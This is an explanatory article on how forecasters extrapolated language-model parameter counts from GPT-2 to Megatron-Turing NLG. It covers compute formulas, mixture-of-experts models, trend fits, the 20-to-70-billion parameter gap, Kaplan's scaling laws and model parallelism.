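# Forecasting language models by parameter count: the tenfold yearly growth of 2019 to 2021 and how it ended

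## What is a parameter count, and why did people forecast with it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The program is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which are adjusted during training on a great deal of text. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion. Between those dates, the largest models grew about ninefold a year. Many people extended that trend to forecast how large later models would be and what they would be able to do, but the largest models it predicted never appeared.

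### From nine parameters to 175 billion

A small neural network might have two inputs, two units in the middle and one output unit. Each middle unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds another number called a bias. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The two middle units together have four weights and two biases. The output unit combines their values using two more weights and one more bias, so the network has nine parameters.

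Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 1. The first middle unit has weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, so it puts out 2. The second unit's sum is below zero, so it puts out 0. With output weights of 0.3 and 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, the network produces 0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is too low. Raising the first output weight from 0.3 to 0.4 brings the answer to 0.9. Training repeats this kind of adjustment many times. For each example, the training program works out which direction to move each parameter to shrink the error, then moves them all slightly.

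Parameter counts get large because each unit in one layer connects to each unit in the next. Two layers of width 2 have 4 weights between them, two layers of width 4 have 16, and two layers of width 12,288 have 151 million.

That last width is the width of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020 and that made parameter counts famous. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives it 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Like nearly all large language models, GPT-3 is a transformer. Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention block, which relates the words of a passage to one another, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. The attention block uses four square grids of width² weights each, and the feed-forward block uses as many weights as eight such grids. This gives the rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for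 Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020): parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width². For GPT-3, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. The rule leaves out the table that turns each of about 50,000 vocabulary items into a row of 12,288 numbers, which adds about 0.6 billion. The total matches the 174.6 billion in the GPT-3 paper's appendix to within rounding.

### Tokens and training compute

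Models process text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or something like 225 billion words, including repeats. Brown and colleagues had collected about 500 billion tokens but used them unevenly, so GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia more than three times and on less than half of the filtered web pages.

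Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. The total arithmetic of training, or training compute (C), is then approximately

C = 6 × N × D

and the unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. The 6 comes from counting operations. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training must then pass backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP per parameter. A finished model needs only the forward pass, so running it (inference) costs about 2N FLOP per token, which for GPT-3 is 350 billion.

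Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP according to the formula. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10²³. The approximation leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in its passage. That would have added between 1 and 2 percent for GPT-3, according to the formula in Kaplan and colleagues. The omission would matter more with much longer passages.

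N and D enter the formula in the same way, so the parameter count alone does not determine how much compute a model's training took. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that, with a fixed compute budget, a developer can trade one for the other, for example by halving the parameters and doubling the training text. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from Facebook, had 355 million parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, while one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had 2.65 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues put their training compute at 4.3 and 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is nearly the same, although the GPT-3 model has more than seven times as many parameters. In 2022, researchers changed their view of which split gives the better model.

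### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The models described so far use every parameter to process every token. These are called dense models, and GPT-3 is one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer built such models at Google and described them in *Switch Transformers* (2021). They replaced some of the feed-forward blocks in an ordinary transformer with many parallel blocks of the same shape, called experts. For each token, a small router computes a score for every expert, turns the scores into probabilities, and sends the token to the expert with the highest probability. It then multiplies that expert's output by the probability, which lets training adjust the router along with the rest of the model. A penalty during training keeps the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. Earlier designs had used two or more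 experts per token, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough.

Adding experts therefore adds parameters but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. A made-up model might have 1 billion parameters that every token uses and eight experts of 1 billion each, of which a token uses one. It has 9 billion total parameters, but each token uses only 2 billion, called the active parameters. Training takes about 6 × 2 billion FLOP per token, so the N in the compute formula has to be the active count. Using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of 4.5.

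The models in the Switch Transformer paper show how much parameter count can increase without a matching increase in computation per sequence (a fixed-length stretch of text). The paper's baseline is T5, a family of dense Google models.

| Model | Kind | Total parameters | FLOP per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | dense | 0.2 billion | 124 billion |
| Switch-Base | mixture-of-experts | 7 billion | 124 billion |
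| T5-XXL | dense | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-XXL | mixture-of-experts | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-C | mixture-of-experts | 1,571 billion | 890 billion |

Switch-C has 2,048 experts in each of its expert layers. It has about 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL but does about a seventh of the arithmetic per sequence. Its parameter count is nine times that of GPT-3, which had appeared only eight months earlier, yet it does the same amount of arithmetic per sequence as a dense T5 of about 1.5 billion parameters.

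Fedus and colleagues set out to show that raising the parameter count helps even when compute stays fixed, and on their main measure it did. After 500,000 training steps, Switch-C had a lower prediction error than T5-XXL (1.043 against 1.095). The advantage was less dependable on tasks. On a standard test of reading comprehension, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL scored 89.6, although Switch-XXL has a quarter of the parameters and does about seven times the arithmetic. The paper describes the relation between parameters, compute per token and task performance as poorly understood.

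Among dense models, a tenfold rise in parameter count means a tenfold rise in the compute needed to process each token, which limits what developers can build. A tenfold rise from extra experts mostly means more memory. The slope of a single trend line through both kinds of model therefore partly reflects when developers switched designs. Careful writers distinguished the two early on. Brown and colleagues claimed ten times the parameters of any previous *non-sparse* model, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of AI statistics, called GPT-3 the largest known *dense* language model. Popular retellings could easily drop these qualifiers.

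### Why forecasters liked the number

People forecast with parameter counts mostly because they could get them. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a dataset of 139 systems from 1952 to 2021 by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used the count because earlier work had linked it to performance, it was a rough proxy for complexity, and papers usually either reported it or described the architecture well enough for a reader to estimate it. Estimating training compute also requires the number of tokens or details of the hardware. Prediction error is even less suitable for comparing models from different developers, because its value depends on how each developer splits text into tokens.

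Epoch AI describes training compute and dataset size as arguably more important than parameter count, and warns that a mixture-of-experts model can reach a high count with far less compute per parameter. It also acknowledges a selection bias that could affect any trend fitted to the data. The compilers tended to include papers that gave their counts readily, particularly papers on large models whose developers wanted to test how large a model could be. The largest system they found, a 12-trillion-parameter program that Facebook used for recommendations, was nearly seventy times the size of GPT-3, though probably no one considered it more capable.

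Parameter counts were also easy to chart. Each model has a single count, and on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, steady percentage growth becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. The GPT-3 paper introduces the model as the next step in a sequence that ran from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion, and 17 billion.

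A second chart from that paper, adapted in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, plotted average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against parameter count. Accuracy rose with size, though Brown and colleagues cautioned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The chart also cannot separate the effect of size from that of training compute. All eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest had about 1,400 times the parameters of the smallest and about 1,400 times the training compute. While developers kept D, the number of training tokens, roughly constant, this made little practical difference because parameter count tracked compute well enough to serve as a proxy for it.

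People also compared parameter counts with the number of synapses in the brain. A synapse connects two nerve cells, and its strength changes with learning, so it seems similar to a weight in a neural network. Technically's popular explainer *model parameters* puts the human brain at roughly 100 trillion synapses and calls them the biological equivalent of parameters. That is about 570 times GPT-3's parameter count, or less than three tenfold increases, so people could extend the trend line to the point where a model matched the brain's count. The comparison is weak because a synapse is a living structure whose behavior depends on timing and chemistry, and nobody has shown that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Even if it were, equal counts would not imply equal ability, because brains and models learn so differently. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) compares GPT-3's dataset of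 around 500 billion tokens with the roughly 6 million words a young American child hears in a year.

### Extrapolating an input

A parameter count is an input metric, meaning that it measures what goes into a system, as a school's budget does. An output metric, such as an exam score, measures the results. Forecasters who extrapolate an input metric project the input and assume that results will follow.

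Such a forecast assumes that parameter counts will keep growing and that results will keep improving as they do. In 2020 and 2021 most of the discussion was about the second assumption. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that several participants expected models to keep improving as they grew much larger than GPT-3. They had some evidence for this, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew, as long as the models had enough data and compute.

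The other assumption deserved more attention than it got. A developer buys chips, electricity and engineers' time, which together set C, and then decides how to divide C between N and D. A projection of N therefore depends on both budgets and design habits, and the habits can change in a month while budgets keep rising. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, estimated that a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million to train under the earlier practice and about $650 million under the practice that replaced it, which called for far more text per parameter. A forecast of "a trillion parameters" made in 2021 would thus have left the training cost uncertain by a factor of 26. Lohn concluded that training compute is the better basis for comparing models.

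## How fast did language models grow from 2019 to 2021?

Growth from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG averaged ninefold a year but was very uneven. Most of it came in three jumps, and the record size for a dense model barely rose for more than a year after GPT-3. The growth rate a forecaster measured therefore depended heavily on the start and end dates they chose.

### The record holders

| Dense model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Multiple of previous record |
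|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | 1.1 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | not a record |
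| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 2.7 |

Developers advertised size as an achievement in itself. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* presents its 8.3-billion-parameter model as the largest transformer language model ever trained, and six months later Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* introduced a 17-billion-parameter model as the largest ever published. Tenfold jumps had also happened before 2020. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, the company's earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters.

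Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 but did not set a record, because *PanGu-α* (2021) had already described a Chinese model with up to 200 billion. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* pointed this out at the time, and also ranked HyperCLOVA, a Korean model from the company Naver, at or above Jurassic-1's size. The table omits HyperCLOVA because its developers' paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), highlights results from a version with 82 billion. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* claims that the model has three times the parameters of the largest existing model of its type, which is right compared with GPT-3 or Jurassic-1, but it has 2.65 times as many as PanGu-α.

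Mixture-of-experts models need their own list, since most of their parameters sit idle for any one token.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Developer | Announced | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |

GShard was a translation system, and outsiders knew little about Wu Dao 2.0. A commenter on *New GPT-3 competitor*, an August 2021 forum post, complained that details of the Wu Dao models were sparse, including how many of their parameters each token used. Parameter counts rose about threefold in a year across these three models, so they do not show steady tenfold yearly growth either.

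### How the endpoints change the rate

The yearly growth factor between two models is the later model's size divided by the earlier one's, raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between them. Megatron-Turing NLG is 353 times the size of GPT-2 and came 32 months later, which gives a yearly growth factor of 353^(12/32), or 9.0. Other pairs of models give very different growth factors.

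| From | To | Months | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 32 | 353-fold | 9.0-fold |
| GPT-2 | Turing-NLG | 12 | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 15 | 117-fold | 45-fold |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 17 | 3.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| GPT-2 | Wu Dao 2.0 (mixture-of-experts) | 28 | 1,167-fold | 21-fold |

Counting the interval in days instead of whole months lowers the 45-fold figure to 41, because the interval is short and the growth is large.

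In the first year, four developers took the record from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters, close to the tenfold rate that people soon compared to Moore's law. GPT-3 then multiplied the record by ten in three months. Over the next 17 months the record only tripled, and nearly all of that growth came at the end, with Megatron-Turing NLG. The "tenfold" line, drawn straight from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG on a logarithmic chart, fits poorly between those two models. It passes through about 23 billion parameters in May 2020, when GPT-3 had 175 billion, and 367 billion in August 2021, when the largest dense model in the table had 200 billion.

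The measured growth rate also depended on the timing of the last jump. In September 2021, the record was still 200 billion parameters, which meant growth of 6.6-fold a year since GPT-2. An announcement in October raised the rate to 9-fold a year.

Some people noticed the slow stretch at the time. *New GPT-3 competitor* remarked that Jurassic-1 was hardly larger than GPT-3, although earlier trends had implied a successor at least ten times larger, and asked whether companies no longer thought such a model was worth the money. It appeared seven months before the 2022 result that changed how developers divide their compute, a timing relevant to explaining what ended the trend. Microsoft's announcement, two months after *New GPT-3 competitor*, instead described the size of leading models as growing exponentially.

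### Fitting a line to 238 models

Seven record holders are too few for a reliable trend. Researchers at Epoch AI instead fitted lines to hundreds of models, including many that never held a record.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 238 systems dating from the 1950s to 2022. Each system met at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or use in an important setting such as a major search engine. When a paper described several sizes of a model, the dataset includes only the largest. The systems include image recognition and game-playing programs as well as language models, and about 80 percent date from after 2010.

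The paper measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year is about 26 percent, and 0.9 is nearly eightfold. The paper also reports R-squared, the share of the variation in model size, on a logarithmic scale, that the fitted line explains. A value of 1 means every model falls exactly on the line, and 0 means the line explains none of the variation.

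| Group | Models | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, under 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, over 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | 209 months | 0.00 |

The first two rows show a sharp acceleration in 2018. The R-squared of 0.31 means that the date explains less than a third of the variation in model size after 2018, as expected in a group that mixes small vision models with giant language models. The slope looks fairly secure, with a stated range of 0.9 to 1.0, but it is little help in estimating the size of any particular model.

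The last two rows split the models after 2018 by size. Those under 20 billion parameters grew about threefold a year. Those over 70 billion, which had existed only since 2020, showed no trend. A single line through both groups is steeper than the line through either, because the very large models appeared late in the period and pulled up the line's right-hand end. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two trends probably described the data better than one. If so, neither group grew at the headline rate of 0.9.

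The researchers warn that the split may be overfitted, since they divided a small sample by both date and size. Sorting models by size before measuring how size changes also tends to make growth within each group look slower. Even if sizes were rising steadily, the only early models above 70 billion parameters would be unusually large for their date, so later models would show less growth over them. Two early mixture-of-experts systems, GShard and Switch, also made the large language models appear to shrink over time. Without those two, the trend for large language models is flat.

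The summary that Villalobos and colleagues published on Epoch AI's website gives the large models a slope of −0.1 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0, and a doubling time of −14.2 months instead of 209. (A negative doubling time is a halving time.) Both versions give the same range for the slope, with a low value of −0.4, a middle value of −0.1 and a high value of 0.2, so the difference does not reflect different data. The web version uses the middle value as its headline figure. Because the range includes both shrinking and growth, neither doubling time means much.

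The web summary also reports 237 systems instead of 238, and growth in language models of four orders of magnitude from 2018 to 2022, where the paper's abstract has five. The summary's opening line, that model size has grown "ten times faster than before since 2018", compares the two slopes, 0.9 and 0.1. It does not mean that models grew tenfold a year.

### The 2021 dataset

In 2021 forecasters had only an earlier version of this work, the dataset of 139 systems used in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. From this data, Epoch AI found that the doubling time for language models had fallen from about a year and a half to between 4 and 8 months, or 2.8- to 8-fold growth a year. The change happened sometime between 2016 and 2018. Epoch AI also estimated the slope by eye and got a doubling time of 3 to 5 months, or 5- to 16-fold growth a year.

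These ranges fit the 2022 results reasonably well. The single line from 2022 is at the fast end of the range of 4 to 8 months, and the line for models under 20 billion parameters is at the slow end. The two datasets share many systems, and several of the same people compiled both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

The compilers described their data as biased and noisy, and said it offered only "weak support" for a break in the trend. They had favored large models, academic work, systems they personally found interesting and papers in English. By the time the dataset appeared, some of the largest dense models were coming from China and Korea. One of the open questions they listed was how long the current growth rates would last.

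### Why so few models had 20 to 70 billion parameters

The 2022 fit splits where it does because few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues call this the parameter gap and credit Derek Jones with spotting it in 2021. The gap opened with the release of GPT-3, which was ten times the size of Turing-NLG, and later models narrowed it from both ends. By 2022 it lay between GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

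Some models did fall in this range. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model, but it met none of the selection criteria. Google had trained a smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, but the dataset included only the largest model from each paper. The researchers found it strange that so few papers had a model of that size as their largest.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, they assumed that the logarithm of model size rises in a straight line with time, plus random scatter in the shape of a bell curve:

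log(size) = β × year + ε

They estimated the slope β and the scatter ε from the real models. Then they generated 238 simulated models with the same dates as the real ones, found the widest gap that had at least ten models on each side, and repeated this 10,000 times. They put the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

The probability of 1 in 100,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thousand runs cannot measure a probability that small directly, so the figure presumably rests on extrapolation. The test also assumes a single growth rate from the 1950s to 2022, although the same paper reports that growth accelerated sharply in 2018. A wide gap could count against that assumption without showing that anything special happens at 20 billion parameters. When the researchers ran the test on language models alone, the probability rose to 0.02. For the mixed group of other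 systems, which includes speech recognition and drawing, it was 0.23. The language model result, based on 71 models of which 12 were above the gap, is suggestive evidence that the gap among language models is real.

One of the two explanations Villalobos and colleagues favor concerns memory. Training stores several extra numbers for each parameter, so a single graphics processor (GPU) with 32 gigabytes of memory could train a model of only about 1 to 2 billion parameters. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) got around this limit by dividing each layer among eight GPUs. In a feed-forward block, each GPU holds some of the columns of the first grid of weights and the matching rows of the second. Each GPU can work through both grids without waiting for the others, and then the eight GPUs add up their partial results. They have to exchange data like this four times per layer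 in each training step, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Those exchanges are faster within a server than between servers. On the machines Nvidia used for Megatron-LM, the links carried 300 gigabytes a second within a server and 100 between servers. A server holds 8 or 16 GPUs, enough to train a model with about 20 billion parameters. To train a larger one, developers had to rewrite their software to spread the model across servers. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia divided the layers into 35 groups, gave each group to a different server, and split every layer among that server's eight GPUs, so one copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. A team that has done this engineering gains little by stopping at 30 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold exists but unsure whether crossing it costs enough to explain the gap, and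 the developers they wrote to did not describe it as a major factor.

The other explanation is competition. After GPT-3, developers who wanted the best results in generating text needed either a model of similar size or a new idea, and everyone else had little reason to spend so much. Most of the models above the gap did set records for generating English or Chinese. Those below it included models for Arabic and Japanese, models that tested new algorithms, and models from research collectives. The researchers considered this the better-supported explanation but noted a weakness. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers, was also ten times larger than earlier language models, and no gap followed it.

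They argued that the gap does not simply separate rich laboratories from poor ones. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all published models below the gap, so a lack of money cannot explain why large companies published almost nothing within it.

### What the fits could support

Both datasets are good evidence that language models began growing much faster in the second half of the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the size of the largest model in a given future year, which is what most people wanted to know.

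One problem is that the fits describe notable models in general. If researchers publish more mid-sized models, the average slope changes even when the record size does not. Fitting only the record holders would measure the right thing, but one unusual model can then change the result, as GPT-3 did. The narrow range around the 2018 to 2022 slope does not help here, because it is valid only if the straight line continues and so excludes the possibility that developers change what they build.

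Even over two years, forecasts differed by a factor of about 80 depending on the trend chosen. Starting from 530 billion parameters in October 2021, ninefold yearly growth gives 43 trillion by October 2023, while the rate since GPT-3 gives 2.5 trillion. The flat trend among models over 70 billion parameters leaves the record at 530 billion. Each of these forecasts had some support in the data.

Hardware limits were a reason to doubt the highest growth rate. Villalobos and colleagues noted that a cluster of 3,072 GPUs could train a dense model with a trillion parameters, and that Summit, then the world's fourth-ranked supercomputer, had nine times as many GPUs. They concluded that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably need larger supercomputers, several supercomputers linked together, or slower kinds of memory. The record parameter count would have passed 10 trillion in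 early 2023 if it had grown ninefold a year from Megatron-Turing NLG.

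## Why did developers spend added compute on size?

Developers put added compute into size mainly because researchers at OpenAI had calculated that this was the best use for it. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, and only a little into more training text. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, published four months later. Methods for spreading one model over many processors made this advice practical to follow, and GPT-3's results gave competitors a reason to build even larger models.

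### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's loss, its average prediction error on text it had not trained on. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.3.

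The loss followed power laws, meaning that multiplying a resource by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. When only one resource was in short supply, the fits were:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute

Compute in the last formula is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16 percent, in tokens by 20 percent, and in compute by 11 percent.

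A model's shape had little effect on its loss. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so a developer could enlarge a model without redesigning it. The experiments also gave much broader evidence on size than on text, since they varied parameters by a factor of about a million but tokens by a factor of only about a thousand.

### From the power laws to a rule

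At first sight the exponents favor text, since ten times the tokens helps more than ten times the parameters. But each of those figures assumes that the other resources are plentiful, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade them off. For that problem Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are constants, and S is the number of training steps, each of which updates every parameter once. The first term is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early.

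Adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the first term by about 0.077 percent, while adding 1 percent to the steps lowers the second by about 0.76 percent. The two changes reduce the loss equally when the second term is a tenth the size of the first. Reaching a given loss with the least compute therefore means stopping training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained to within about 2 percent of that level. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

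As the model grows, the first term shrinks slowly, so the second can shrink slowly too, and that takes few extra steps. The measured rule for dividing a budget was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." By its estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the added text would go into larger batches (the tokens a model processes before each update), with only about 7 percent more steps. Over a billionfold increase in compute, model size would grow 3.7 million times and the amount of training text about 270 times.

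This was a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that, without a theory to explain the fits, they could not be sure when to trust them. They also noted that Hestness and colleagues had found the reverse in 2017, that the text needed to grow faster than the model. They cautioned that short training runs might need a different learning rate (the size of each update), which was close to a flaw that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) later identified.

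The formulas contradicted each other at large scales. If training text grew only as C^0.27, there would eventually be too little of it to reach the loss that the compute formula predicted. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the contradiction would appear at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, training Megatron-Turing NLG took about 9,900 petaflop-days.

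### How closely developers followed it

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the growth in model size directly to Kaplan's result. They add that many developers also copied GPT-3's training setup, including its 300 billion tokens. Their paper lists the token counts for five large dense models, including LaMDA, a Google model for conversation, and Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021. The last column below shows the result of applying Kaplan's formula to each model's compute.

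| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Best size by Kaplan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 310 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 320 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 650 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 440 billion |
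| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 170 billion |

After GPT-3, developers increased model size faster than Kaplan's rule advised. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the rule, its parameters would have grown by a factor of 2.7^0.73, or 2.1, to about 364 billion, and its training tokens by a factor of 1.3, to about 393 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia instead tripled the parameters and cut the tokens by a tenth. DeepMind trained Gopher on as many tokens as GPT-3, so all of the added compute went into size. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while the rule would have given it 247 billion.

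In absolute terms, however, every model in the table was smaller than Kaplan's formula recommended. The full formula is N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73, where C is the minimum compute in petaflop-days, about half of what a developer uses when training at the recommended batch size. (Hoffmann and colleagues read it the same way, since they give Kaplan's best size at 10²¹ FLOP as 4.68 billion parameters.) For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens, roughly half a token per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on more than three times as many tokens per parameter. Later developers moved closer to the recommended size, and Megatron-Turing NLG came closest, at 82 percent.

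Kaplan and colleagues calculated that any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size would need at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who believed this had little reason to run expensive tests to find the exact split of compute between model size and training data.

The low token counts were not due to a shortage of text. Microsoft and Nvidia assembled about 339 billion tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG but trained the model on only half of the two largest portions, which were snapshots of the web. They chose two snapshots to get about 150 billion tokens, which suggests they collected as much as they thought they needed. Gopher's 300 billion tokens came from a collection of more than 2 trillion, judging by the shares and repetition rates in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

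### Spreading a model across processors

The obstacle to size was memory. During training, each parameter needs about 20 bytes: 6 for the parameter itself, stored at two levels of precision, 6 for the latest computed adjustment, and 8 for two running averages used to compute later adjustments. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, which comes to 10.6 terabytes. It was trained on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so storing these values alone would have filled 133 of them.

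Tensor parallelism, the layer-splitting method in Megatron-LM, works best within a single server. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 20 bytes each. The limit is lower in practice because training also stores intermediate results.

Pipeline parallelism gets past that limit by giving successive groups of layers, called stages, to different servers. Each server only has to pass on the output of its last layer, so slower connections are good enough. But later servers sit idle until the first results reach them, and earlier ones sit idle at the end. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each batch into small pieces and processing them one after another. With M pieces and P stages, training runs at M / (M + P − 1) of the ideal speed. Megatron-Turing NLG had 35 stages, so 140 pieces would give about 80 percent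 of the ideal speed and 280 pieces about 89 percent.

Microsoft and Nvidia could also run several 280-GPU copies of the model at once, each on a different part of the batch. In tests, each GPU ran at 126 trillion FLOP a second with eight copies and at 113 trillion, or 36 percent of its maximum, with 12 copies on 3,360 GPUs. The companies thought the best clusters of the time had enough computing power to train models with trillions of parameters.

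Parallel hardware also suited large models better than long training runs. Training steps must run one after another, and a developer cannot keep enlarging the batches to make up for fewer steps, because very large batches waste compute and can harm the model. A larger model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the most compute-efficient size would need 45 percent fewer steps but 20 percent more compute. A company with thousands of GPUs and a deadline could reasonably choose the larger model to finish training sooner.

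Sparse layers, the basis of mixture-of-experts models, let developers add parameters with little extra arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested sparsity as a possible way to train large networks faster, and in 2021 Google followed Switch with GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion total parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia, which developed dense models, considered it unclear whether sparse models got as much out of each parameter or handled new material as well as dense ones did. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Clark and colleagues that extra experts help less as models grow, but they caution that the experiments used a fixed number of tokens and may have understated the benefit.

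### Competing with GPT-3

A lower loss is of little use to a customer, so developers also needed evidence that size improved what models could do, which GPT-3 provided. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training on a labeled dataset. They expected this ability to improve with size, as loss had, and found that accuracy rose faster with size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples and 71.2 percent with several. The higher score beat systems trained specifically for the task under the same conditions.

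Microsoft and Nvidia said they continued the trend because of improvements like these. Hoffmann and colleagues described a "race to train larger and larger models" that was producing worse models than the same compute could have produced. Villalobos and colleagues expected a sudden jump in size to push well-funded rivals to spend more and to drive others out of the competition.

These accounts support the view that developers were competing for the best results and that size was the accepted way to win. The evidence that they wanted the size record for its own sake is weaker. They advertised the record, but a company would do that whatever its reason for building the model.

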